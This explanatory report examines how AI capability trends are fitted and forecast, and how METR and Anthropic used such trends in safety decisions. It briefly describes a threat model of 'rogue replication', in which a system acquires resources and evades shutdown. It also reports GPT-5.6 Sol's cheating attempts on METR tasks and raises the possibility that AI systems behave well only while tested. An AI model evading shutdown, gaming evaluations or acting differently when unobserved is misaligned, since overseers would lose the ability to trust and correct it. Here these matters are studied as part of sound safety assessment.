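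An earlier comparison on similar data had reached the opposite conclusion because the two curves were fitted with different losses. After GPT-5's release, a forum post reported that a hyperbola, on which the horizon soon becomes infinite, fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential, with a total error of 0.21 against 1.29. The poster had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors on the horizons. When another forum member fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The original poster accepted the correction.

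A forecaster who doesn't want a 2027 forecast to depend on GPT-2 can leave out old systems and still measure proportional errors, so this goal doesn't require the plateau paper's choice. METR's line from 2024 takes this approach, and it gives faster growth.

METR objects to sigmoids for a different reason. The early part of a sigmoid is almost exactly exponential, and doubling the ceiling while moving the inflection point one doubling time later leaves that part almost unchanged. So as long as growth in the horizon has not slowed, tiny changes in the data can produce very different ceilings. This explains how METR could find an inflection point far in the future and the plateau paper could find one in the past. It is also a reason for caution about METR's own conclusion, because a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling would fit its data about as well as the exponential does.

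Later measurements are strong evidence against a ceiling near 200 minutes. METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before the paper appeared, but the interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes was too wide to rule out the ceiling. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling. The newer figures come from a different task suite, but that suite raised no system's estimate by more than 55%. Raising the ceiling by 55% gives about 5.2 hours, still just below the lower end for Opus 4.6. METR then put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its suite could reliably measure.

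The two-component model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and flattens only after that. By then, METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest systems well, and a suite that runs out of hard tasks can make steady progress look like a plateau. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 or 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was treated. Those estimates could support either a plateau or rapid growth.

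METR's November 2026 update is better evidence because its tasks are longer. According to Newsroom America, it found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. There was no general plateau by then, at least on tasks a computer can grade. The update had so few tasks requiring judgment that a plateau on them would be hard to distinguish from slow progress.

The plateau paper's stated aim was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and it said continued exponential growth was also plausible. It achieves that limited aim, since fitting the same curve shape to almost the same data can give a ceiling of three hours or no visible ceiling. Its estimate of the inflection date is less well supported, because it depends on a loss function that gives very little weight to most of the data. *Position*, a version for the ICML 2026 conference, calls for more rigorous ways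 of evaluating AI forecasts.

### Six routes to a benchmark score

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast benchmark scores for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps. They tested their forecasting methods on past data before using one to predict future scores. The simplest methods fitted an S-curve that predicted the benchmark score directly from a model's release date or from the computing power used to train it.

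Other methods first used a straight line to predict an intermediate measure of general capability, then used an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The intermediate measure was either the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two systems and pick the better one, or PC-1, the single combination of benchmark scores that accounts for most of the differences between systems. With two inputs and three routes to a benchmark score, there were six methods in total.

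The researchers divided 38 systems into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The scores came from six benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. The table gives the root mean square error for the best systems of their time, where 0.10 means ten percentage points.

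| Intermediate measure | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The ranking of inputs depended on which systems the researchers were trying to predict. In another test, they used release date, training compute, Elo and PC-1 to predict the scores of all 38 systems. Release date did worst, with an error of 0.146, because weak and strong systems are released at the same time. Yet the two best methods for predicting the frontier both start from release date. An evaluator who chose inputs by their error across all systems would have rejected the one that worked best for frontier systems, which matter most.

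For the forecast, the researchers chose the second-best method, from release date through Elo, because they had Elo ratings for nearly all the leading systems but lacked some of the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. This seems reasonable, since the difference of 0.013 is small for a noisy test. The change of target was a larger problem, because the backtest used question-and-answer benchmarks and windows as short as two months, while the forecast concerned agents about a year later.

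Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 AI systems would solve 54% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available one. Systems taking SWE-bench Verified must fix real faults in open-source software, and automated tests check the results. By August 2025 the best score was about 75%, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong. In November Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the higher forecast. The lower forecast was for the researchers' own scaffold, which stopped each run after 50 messages, so it cannot be compared directly with developers' published scores.

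A six-point miss is within the error expected from the backtest. Progress was slower than predicted, but the researchers had warned that reasoning might make it faster, because they had fitted their curves almost entirely to systems from before the reasoning era.

Flaws in the benchmark make the comparison less informative. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that its systems often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If the faulty tests reject every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, which is below the forecast. The audit also found that leading systems had seen some of the problems during training, which could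 raise their scores.

The S-curve had an upper limit of 100%, but the actual limit was lower, and backtests on other benchmarks would not have revealed this. A score close to the forecast could therefore come from real skill, memorised answers, or both, so even an accurate forecast would have left a reviewer unsure how well the systems could program.

### Structural breaks

A structural break, a lasting change in the relationship underlying the earlier data, can make a forecast badly wrong, as happened in METR's data around the arrival of reasoning systems. On the new suite, GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, a later version had 3.6 minutes in November, and GPT-4o had about 5 minutes in May 2024. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons predicts about 6 minutes for February 2025, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that month, had a horizon of 60 minutes.

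The change looks much smaller against the long-run trend. METR found that horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. At that rate from GPT-4 onwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have had a horizon of about 43 minutes. The long-run rate averages a slow stretch and the fast one that followed. But METR fitted it to data that include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors, so its accuracy here does not show that a forecaster in 2024 should have trusted it.

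The date of a break can be as uncertain as its size. One analyst repeatedly removed a random fifth of METR's record-setting systems and fitted two joined lines to the rest. The median break was in April 2024, and 90% of the estimates fell between the start of 2023 and May 2024. Nearly all the estimates fall before the release of o1-preview. Developers may have already begun to use reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and long reasoning may have come later as one of its results. Epoch AI notes that reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer arrived within a few months of one another.

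The forecast depends on what caused the faster trend, which the curve through past horizons can't show. If the cause is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the trend should continue for programming and mathematics as long as developers can expand that training, but it may never extend to work that is hard to grade. If the cause is using more computing power for each answer, the trend may slow when that becomes too expensive.

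Estimates for cyber tasks have also needed revision. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, estimated in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the length of cyber tasks that systems could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, when it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest systems were above that trend. If a reviewer's threshold is two doublings away, a change in the doubling time from eight months to four would cut the time left to prepare from 16 months to eight.

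Backtesting cannot protect a forecaster from this if the past data contain no break. Let q be the chance that a break occurs within the forecast period. A candidate's expected error is then

(1 − q) · (error without a break) + q · (error after a break)

A backtest over a steady period estimates only the first error, not the second, and provides little information about q. Suppose the data cover five separate half-years without a break. If the chance of a break in each half-year were 45%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with a nearly even chance of a break in the next six months.

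The missing error can change which candidate is best. Suppose one forecaster fits a line to all the data since 2019, and another uses only the last year. In steady periods, the long line has an average error of 0.4 doublings and the short one 0.6, because the short line is fitted to fewer systems. After a break, the long line adapts slowly and has an error of 2.0, compared with 1.2 for the short one. The short line has the lower expected error whenever q is above 20%, but the long line would nearly always have the lower error in a backtest over a steady period.

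A backtest that spans one break is better because it shows how quickly each candidate recovers. But it is only one case, and the next break may go in the other direction. A candidate that did well by responding quickly to the 2024 acceleration could also mistake a few weak releases for the start of a plateau. METR's later work at Anthropic found another apparent change of slope around October 2025. Two breaks in seven years are too few to estimate how often breaks occur, so q has to come largely from knowing what developers are changing in their training methods and how far they can take those changes.

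## Safety decisions that rested on a fitted trend

In November 2025, METR used a fitted trend to judge whether OpenAI's next systems could become dangerous within six months. In April 2026, Anthropic used one to look for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. Both organisations published enough detail for outsiders to follow the reasoning and compare it with later results.

### METR's projection for OpenAI

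METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI system for programming, with two dangers in mind. One was AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which a system acquires and keeps the resources it needs to run independently of people, and evades shutdown. A developer could have either kind of system before releasing it, so METR tried to estimate an upper limit on the capabilities of what OpenAI might build over the next six months.

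GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes. METR compared this with two trends from its earlier work, in which horizons doubled every seven months or every four. The result fell between the two predictions and was compatible with both, so it wasn't enough to determine which trend to extend, although over six months the slower trend implies growth by a factor of 1.8 and the faster by 2.8.

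METR resampled its data many times, and for each sample it estimated the growth rate of OpenAI's time horizons and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It then projected each sample's horizon forward at that sample's growth rate, starting 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI might already have had an equally capable system in-house. For each future date, it took the horizon that 97.5% of the projections stayed below. For April 2026, this was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon.

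The 60 days account for part of this margin. With a doubling time of four months, 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to about 6.4 hours in five months and about 9 hours in seven. The rest of the margin comes from uncertainty about the growth rate and the starting point. METR also allowed for other ways of extending the trend. It expected most of them to give an upper limit below 20 hours and based its conclusion on the 20-hour figure.

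METR gave no danger threshold in hours, but it judged that a system with a 20-hour horizon would still fall short of what a tenfold speed-up or rogue replication requires. Such a system would fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing with it, and its 80% horizon would be about four times shorter. METR had also found that systems do worse in messy real settings than on its test tasks. A tenfold speed-up looked unlikely because reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write the code. Rogue replication looked very unlikely because a system would have to carry out much more complex operations reliably while people such as fraud investigators tried to catch it.

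The conclusion applied only "if trends hold". METR said it could not rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in computing power. METR also relied, without independent verification, on OpenAI's statements that the company had not suppressed the relevant capabilities, had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence against METR's main results. METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. It then used confidential information from the company to confirm that the 20-hour limit was reasonable, so outsiders can't check that confirmation.

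| Projection or measurement | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Projected upper limit for April 2026 | 13 hours 25 minutes |
| Wider upper limit | 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, estimated in February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or 71 without the cheating attempts |

Mythos Preview, the best system of spring 2026, had a time horizon above the projected limit of 13 hours 25 minutes. Its horizon may also have exceeded 20 hours, but METR's tasks could not measure reliably beyond 16. The comparison is less damaging for METR because the projection covered only OpenAI's systems, while Mythos Preview is Anthropic's, and because METR had changed its task suite in January, which raised some systems' horizons by up to 55%. Raising the projected limit by 55% gives nearly 21 hours.

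The closest test of the projection is GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that METR measured about two months after the projected date. Its horizon of 11.3 hours is below the limit, but only if cheating attempts count as failures. Counting them as successes raises it to over 270 hours. In November, METR had made the same change for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then the current system. That raised its horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, which METR said would not change its conclusions. That check was a poor guide to the later systems the projection was supposed to cover.

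As a warning about measurement, the November report also gave the horizon of a hypothetical system that matched the best existing system on every task. METR calculated this as about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes after removing seven possibly faulty tasks. The projected limit lay between these figures, so METR's task suite at the time could hardly have shown that a system had passed it.

The low-risk conclusion has held up better than the projection. In spring 2026 METR agreed that Opus 4.6, whose horizon was already close to the projected limit, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument depended at least as much on the step from horizons to harm as on the trend, and for that step METR had no fitted candidate model, only its experience of how AI systems perform in practice. A large error in the trend could therefore leave the conclusion intact. But without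 a threshold, readers can't tell what horizon would have changed it.

### A survey in place of saturated tests

By February 2026, Anthropic's automated tests were mostly too easy to rule out dangerous research ability. In its risk report that month, the company argued that Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic system posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

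The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even 16 such answers could not show that the chance was very low. Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the system met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

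METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its opening line described the survey as a main input for ruling that level in or out. METR's own experiments with programmers had already made it sceptical that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

METR's other main objection was to the question itself, because AI could greatly speed up progress without replacing researchers entirely, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons outside Anthropic's report. Its own tests suggested the same, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating research in a dangerous field.

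In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about its next system, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it followed up with the respondents, as they had the previous time, but it reported the answers without following up.

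### Two lines through Anthropic's index

Anthropic added a fitted trend to this evidence in the system card for Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new system. Under Anthropic's policy, AI can reach the threshold for automated research either by replacing the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or by dramatically accelerating AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

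To measure the pace, Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI. The index covers about 300 AI systems, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and systems appear in both the internal and public data, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Anthropic then took the best-scoring configuration of each of its own systems and kept only the systems that had set a new company record. It chose a breakpoint and fitted one straight line to the records before it and another to those after it. The slope ratio is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

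Anthropic calculated the ratio of growth after the breakpoint to growth before it, placing the breakpoint at each of the three systems before Mythos Preview. The results ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the card, reports that the lowest ratio came from placing the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year.

Much of this range probably comes from dividing the same gain by different lengths of time. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, as quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above an earlier trend of 13.6 points a year. Suppose the later line starts at a system on that trend and ends at Mythos Preview. If the two systems came out six months apart, the extra 5.8 points add 11.6 points a year to the later slope, and the ratio is 1.9. If they came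 out two months apart, the extra points add 34.8 a year, and the ratio is 3.6.

A short line also magnifies errors in the scores. In its July card, Anthropic gave its newest systems 95% intervals of roughly four points on either side. Suppose both scores in the example have independent errors of that size and the true growth rate has not changed. The two-month line will still show the growth rate at least doubling about one time in five, and the six-month line about one time in a hundred. Systems probably share some errors, which would make these false alarms rarer, but the two-month line would still produce more of them.

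Anthropic checked the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and systems. It also recalculated the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new system had looked like a break when it appeared. The card calls the ratio relatively stable when it introduces these checks, but concludes that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. Anthropic published no figures from the checks, so readers can't tell how much it varied. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, because few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

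Anthropic intended the ratio mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasoned that if overall progress has not sped up, AI is probably not speeding it up. This inference holds only if the other causes of progress are steady. If new ideas were becoming harder to find, or computing power were growing more slowly, AI could make up the difference and the trend would stay straight. The ratio couldn't rule out acceleration for Mythos Preview in any case, so the finding depended on what had caused the bend in the trend.

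### What caused the bend

Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains it could identify and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the research was confidential. It gave external reviewers more detail.

It also pointed out that the gain reflected work done with earlier AI systems, whereas the threshold concerns what Mythos Preview would contribute to later ones. This is correct, but it exposes a weakness of the slope ratio as an early warning: the ratio can reveal an acceleration that has already begun, but it can't rule out that the system under review will start one.

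For the third argument, staff estimated how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. Anthropic argued that progress rises much less than productivity, partly because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that progress was less than twice as fast, and that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

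If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power, the result of this step depends heavily on that power. If a 40-fold gain in productivity is needed to double the pace, the power is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by about 30%. If the power were 0.5, a fourfold gain would double the pace and reach the threshold. Anthropic did not publish the value it used.

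The fourfold figure is doubtful too. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that it's unclear what Anthropic meant by productivity uplift, or how far the company endorsed the number. Taken literally, the figure would mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The post says that an uplift that large would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner.

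Anthropic followed up early claims by its staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases, the system had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that looking only at positive claims introduces some selection bias.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier system. Its main reason was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

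### Claude Opus 4.7 and later systems

Two candidate models could explain Mythos Preview's score. The jump may have been a single step, after which scores rise at the old rate from a higher level. Or the growth rate may have increased, in which case later systems should move further and further above the old trend. With only one system above the trend, the data couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

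The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only about 1.0 point above the old trend, which is within the margin of error. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as confirmation that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its larger size. The result counts against a faster rate for all of Anthropic's systems. It's weaker evidence that Mythos Preview would not speed up research, because Opus 4.7 followed Mythos Preview so soon that much of the work on it must already have been done.

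| System | Position relative to the old trend | Counted in the slope ratio? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | About 5.8 points above | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1.0 point above | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | On the trend | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Above, by a jump similar to Mythos Preview's | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Above | No |

Anthropic concluded each time that the new system had not crossed the threshold. For Opus 4.8, it carried over its conclusions about Mythos Preview because Opus 4.8 was less capable, and did not run a new staff survey. For Mythos 5, it argued that capability was improving at a roughly constant rate and "not further accelerating". If Mythos 5 was as far above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been, growth between April and June had returned to the old rate, which favours the single step.

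But the threshold concerns whether AI has dramatically increased the pace of progress, not whether the pace is still increasing. If the pace had doubled once and then held steady, progress would also show no further acceleration. Anthropic's other evidence against a doubling was its unpublished internal measures of how much AI sped up research.

Opus 5 fits the explanation based on size less well. Anthropic reported that it was the first Opus-class system to score above the trend. It scored 162.1, slightly above Mythos 5's 161.3, though the difference was well within the error. Anthropic did not interpret the result as another change of slope, but called the evidence inconclusive.

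METR's October assessment was less reassuring because it attributed to AI most of a roughly twofold speed-up that began around October 2025. The speed-up began close to the Opus 4.5 breakpoint and is close in size to the ratio of 1.86 estimated from it, so the estimate based on the longer period seems to have been more accurate. METR's attribution is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's April explanation, although AI's contribution may have grown between April and October.

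### Rules fixed before the results

An evaluator who chooses a breakpoint after seeing the scores may favour one that supports the expected answer, even without meaning to. One safeguard is to write down beforehand which systems and benchmarks count, which trend models will be compared, how the evaluator will choose among them, and what result would change the safety decision. Epoch AI did part of this when it decided in advance to judge its eight curves mainly by their six-month error.

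METR says it set the 60-day allowance before it had OpenAI's information, but it doesn't say when it chose the other parts of the method. It described one extrapolation in detail and only mentioned that many others were possible. It was more open about the measured horizon, publishing results under different rules on cheating, tasks and scaffolds.

METR also corrected a flaw in its earlier approach. Its earlier report on GPT-5 had covered future systems only if they improved on GPT-5 by no more than GPT-5 had improved on o3. A larger jump would have fallen outside the claim, so it could not have shown the claim to be wrong. In November METR switched to a six-month period, which makes the projection easier to test. The projection still excludes exceptional breakthroughs, which leaves some room to explain a miss.

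Anthropic's policy gave a doubling as its example of dramatic acceleration, so the company did not choose that number to suit the slope ratio. But Anthropic introduced the ratio in the card for the system that bent the trend, and outsiders can't tell whether it settled the method before seeing the score. Anthropic partly made up for this by publishing the range of ratios across three breakpoints, which shows how much the result depended on the choice of breakpoint. The card gives no rule for choosing a breakpoint, or for how much evidence Anthropic would have needed to attribute the bend to AI.

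The April method left out systems that did not advance the company's record. Opus 5 had the highest score so far, but Anthropic left it out of the ratio and described its score as statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. This choice is sensible, and a difference of 0.8 points would probably change the ratio very little. But the published rule did not cover near-ties, and Anthropic appears to have decided how to treat this one after it had the score.

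The evidence behind the scores also changed from card to card. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Opus 4.8 and 25 for earlier launches. The July card lists 67 benchmarks for Mythos 5 and 40 for Opus 5. Anthropic recalculates the whole index each time, so older scores also change. Running a core set of benchmarks, chosen in advance, on every system would make it easier to distinguish a change in capability from a change in the tests.

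If a new class of larger systems appears unexpectedly, a fixed rule written for the older ones could lead evaluators to mistake a one-time jump for a lasting acceleration. Evaluators can depart from the rule when they have a good reason, as long as they also report the result under the original rule so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on the change.

A developer that wants to keep its benchmarks secret could give its rules to an outside reviewer before testing begins, but this would protect the public only if the reviewer were free to report that the developer broke them. OpenAI and Anthropic already share confidential material with METR. However, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February risk report. METR did not change its conclusions because of OpenAI's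 review, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

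## When a good predictive record misleads

Reviewers who cannot test a candidate model on the target often rely on its predictive record, meaning its past predictions and their outcomes. People judge forecasters and theories the same way, and a developer whose earlier systems caused no disasters can cite that history when it releases the next one. A good record is usually some evidence that the candidate is right about the target, but how much depends on how likely the same record would have been if the candidate were wrong.

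### Rivals that predict the same past

Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two candidates A and B,

P(A | record) / P(B | record) = P(A) / P(B) × P(record | A) / P(record | B)

To update the odds on candidate model A over candidate B, a reviewer multiplies the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability A gave the observed outcomes divided by the probability B gave them. Suppose both gave each of 20 events a 90% chance, and all 20 happened. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a reviewer who favoured neither candidate should still favour neither. If a 21st event then happens that A gave an 80% chance and B gave 20%, the odds move to 4 to 1 for A.

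The 20 correct calls count against a candidate that gave each event a 50% chance, by a factor of about 127,000. A record can therefore rule out poor candidates without helping to choose between the good ones, as with the growth curves that fitted METR's horizons equally well.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Choose a future date, and call a thing "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same perfect record, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after the date.

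Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions a date, since which terms need a date depends on the language. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (green and blue exchanged) would need a date to define "green". He proposed that people should extend the terms they have long used successfully in predictions, which he called entrenched. Whether or not he was right, the preference for "green" has to be based on something other than the observed emeralds.

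In AI evaluation, a grue-like hypothesis can be natural, for example that a system behaves well only until it leaves the test environment. Developers train and select AI systems on behaviour they can observe, which could produce a system that behaves differently elsewhere, whereas there is no known reason for emeralds to change colour on a certain date. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss the possibility as a mere philosophical puzzle, and has little history with such systems to help judge it.

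### Luck and shared bets

Suppose 100 people each answer seven yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. Each has a 1-in-128 chance of getting all seven right, and the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (127/128)^100 ≈ 54%

The winner's chance of getting the next question right is still 50%. The winning record is too optimistic for the same reason as the lowest held-out error among candidate models, but a reader who hears only from the winner can't see how many others took part.

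A record that some people could earn by luck can still be useful. Suppose five of the 100 have real skill and answer each question correctly 80% of the time. Each of them has a 21% chance of a perfect score, so on average about one skilled person and 0.74 guessers will get one. Someone with a perfect score has a 59% chance of being skilled, up from 5% before the score was known. If only one person in 100 were skilled, that chance would be 21%, so the same record is more likely to reflect skill in a field where skill is common.

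The best-known evidence for trusting predictive records comes from a four-year forecasting competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) describes how Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited online volunteers and grouped the top 2%, whom they called superforecasters, into teams. These teams won easily against more than 25,000 forecasters and also beat the intelligence agency's own analysts.

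*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that superforecasters are by definition people whose forecasts turned out well, and that tournament questions are much tidier than real problems. The first objection would be serious if superforecasters had stopped doing well after being selected, but they continued to do well, which luck alone could not explain. The second is harder to answer, because organisers need questions that will have a clear answer fairly soon, and the danger a safety reviewer cares about may not fit such questions.

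Counting correct predictions also overstates the evidence when many of them depend on the same fact. Ten questions about whether AI systems will pass ten benchmarks by a certain date are close to one question about whether progress stays fast. Someone who guesses "fast" and answers accordingly has nearly an even chance of getting all ten right, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the questions were independent coin flips.

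*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how betting on a single outcome can distort a ranking of AI forecasters. A forecaster in 2023 who thinks the coming US presidential election is a toss-up can pick a winner anyway and answer every question about 2025 politics on that assumption. This gives an excellent score half the time and fails completely otherwise. A forecaster who does this is much more likely to top the ranking than one who gives honest probabilities.

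A real case comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters predicted short- and long-term threats to humanity. Four of its questions concerned AI achievements: scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension), and a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes. The last column divides one group's probability by the other's.

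| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. If the same fast trend caused all four, the evidence is closer to a single ratio of about 3. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, and we can't tell where from the list of outcomes. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen and on carbon capture, and the two groups were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions.

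### Backtests that contain the future

A backtest on past events produces a record quickly, but it works only if the forecaster doesn't know the outcomes, which is hard to guarantee with AI forecasters.

The choice of questions in a backtest can give away the answers. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. An AI forecaster backtested on that question in 2025 can infer from the date that the answer is no, because a backtest uses only settled questions and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, were trivial for similar reasons. On a third set, generated from news articles by other researchers, even weak classifiers used shortcuts to get over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

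Searches leak information too. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology appeared prominently, although most of the world took no interest in it until the pandemic. The articles may have been old, but the search engine had ranked them using later knowledge. The date at which an AI system's training data supposedly ends is also unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in mid-November, once a prompt told it that its cutoff was November. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the visit in October.)

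People who build candidate models can benefit from hindsight too, as Epoch AI did with its separate trends for reasoning systems. Predictions published before the outcome avoid this problem, but a record of them takes years to accumulate.

### Short-range accuracy and long-range risk

Even an honest record of independent predictions may come from questions that have little to do with the target. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and another at 1%. If each spreads the risk evenly over the years from 2022, they put the chance of a catastrophe in the first three years at 0.9% and 0.04%. If those years pass without a catastrophe, the odds on which forecaster is right shift by less than 1%. If the more worried forecaster expects all the danger after 2030, the odds do not shift.

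By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on these with their estimates of various risks by 2100, to see whether short-range accuracy goes with any particular view of long-range risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

For now, this result means that we cannot settle the argument about AI risk by asking whose recent predictions did best. Skill may still matter for long-range forecasts. With 38 questions, several of them driven by the same trends, a participant's accuracy is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. Nobody yet knows the outcomes for 2100, so even a strong correlation would only have shown which estimates accurate people prefer.

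Participants still had some skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. But individuals failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule can have an excellent record on such questions and still be useless for predicting a catastrophe, because it never predicts change.

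Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, had already pointed out that experts and superforecasters often agreed on the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the existential risks those questions were supposed to predict. If people who are worried about 2100 and people who are not expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show which group was right.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and that they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Karger and his colleagues think people may look more freely for evidence that confirms their views when no embarrassing result is due soon. That would explain both findings, but someone who sincerely expects the danger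 to come from AI systems that do not exist yet would also make moderate short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones.

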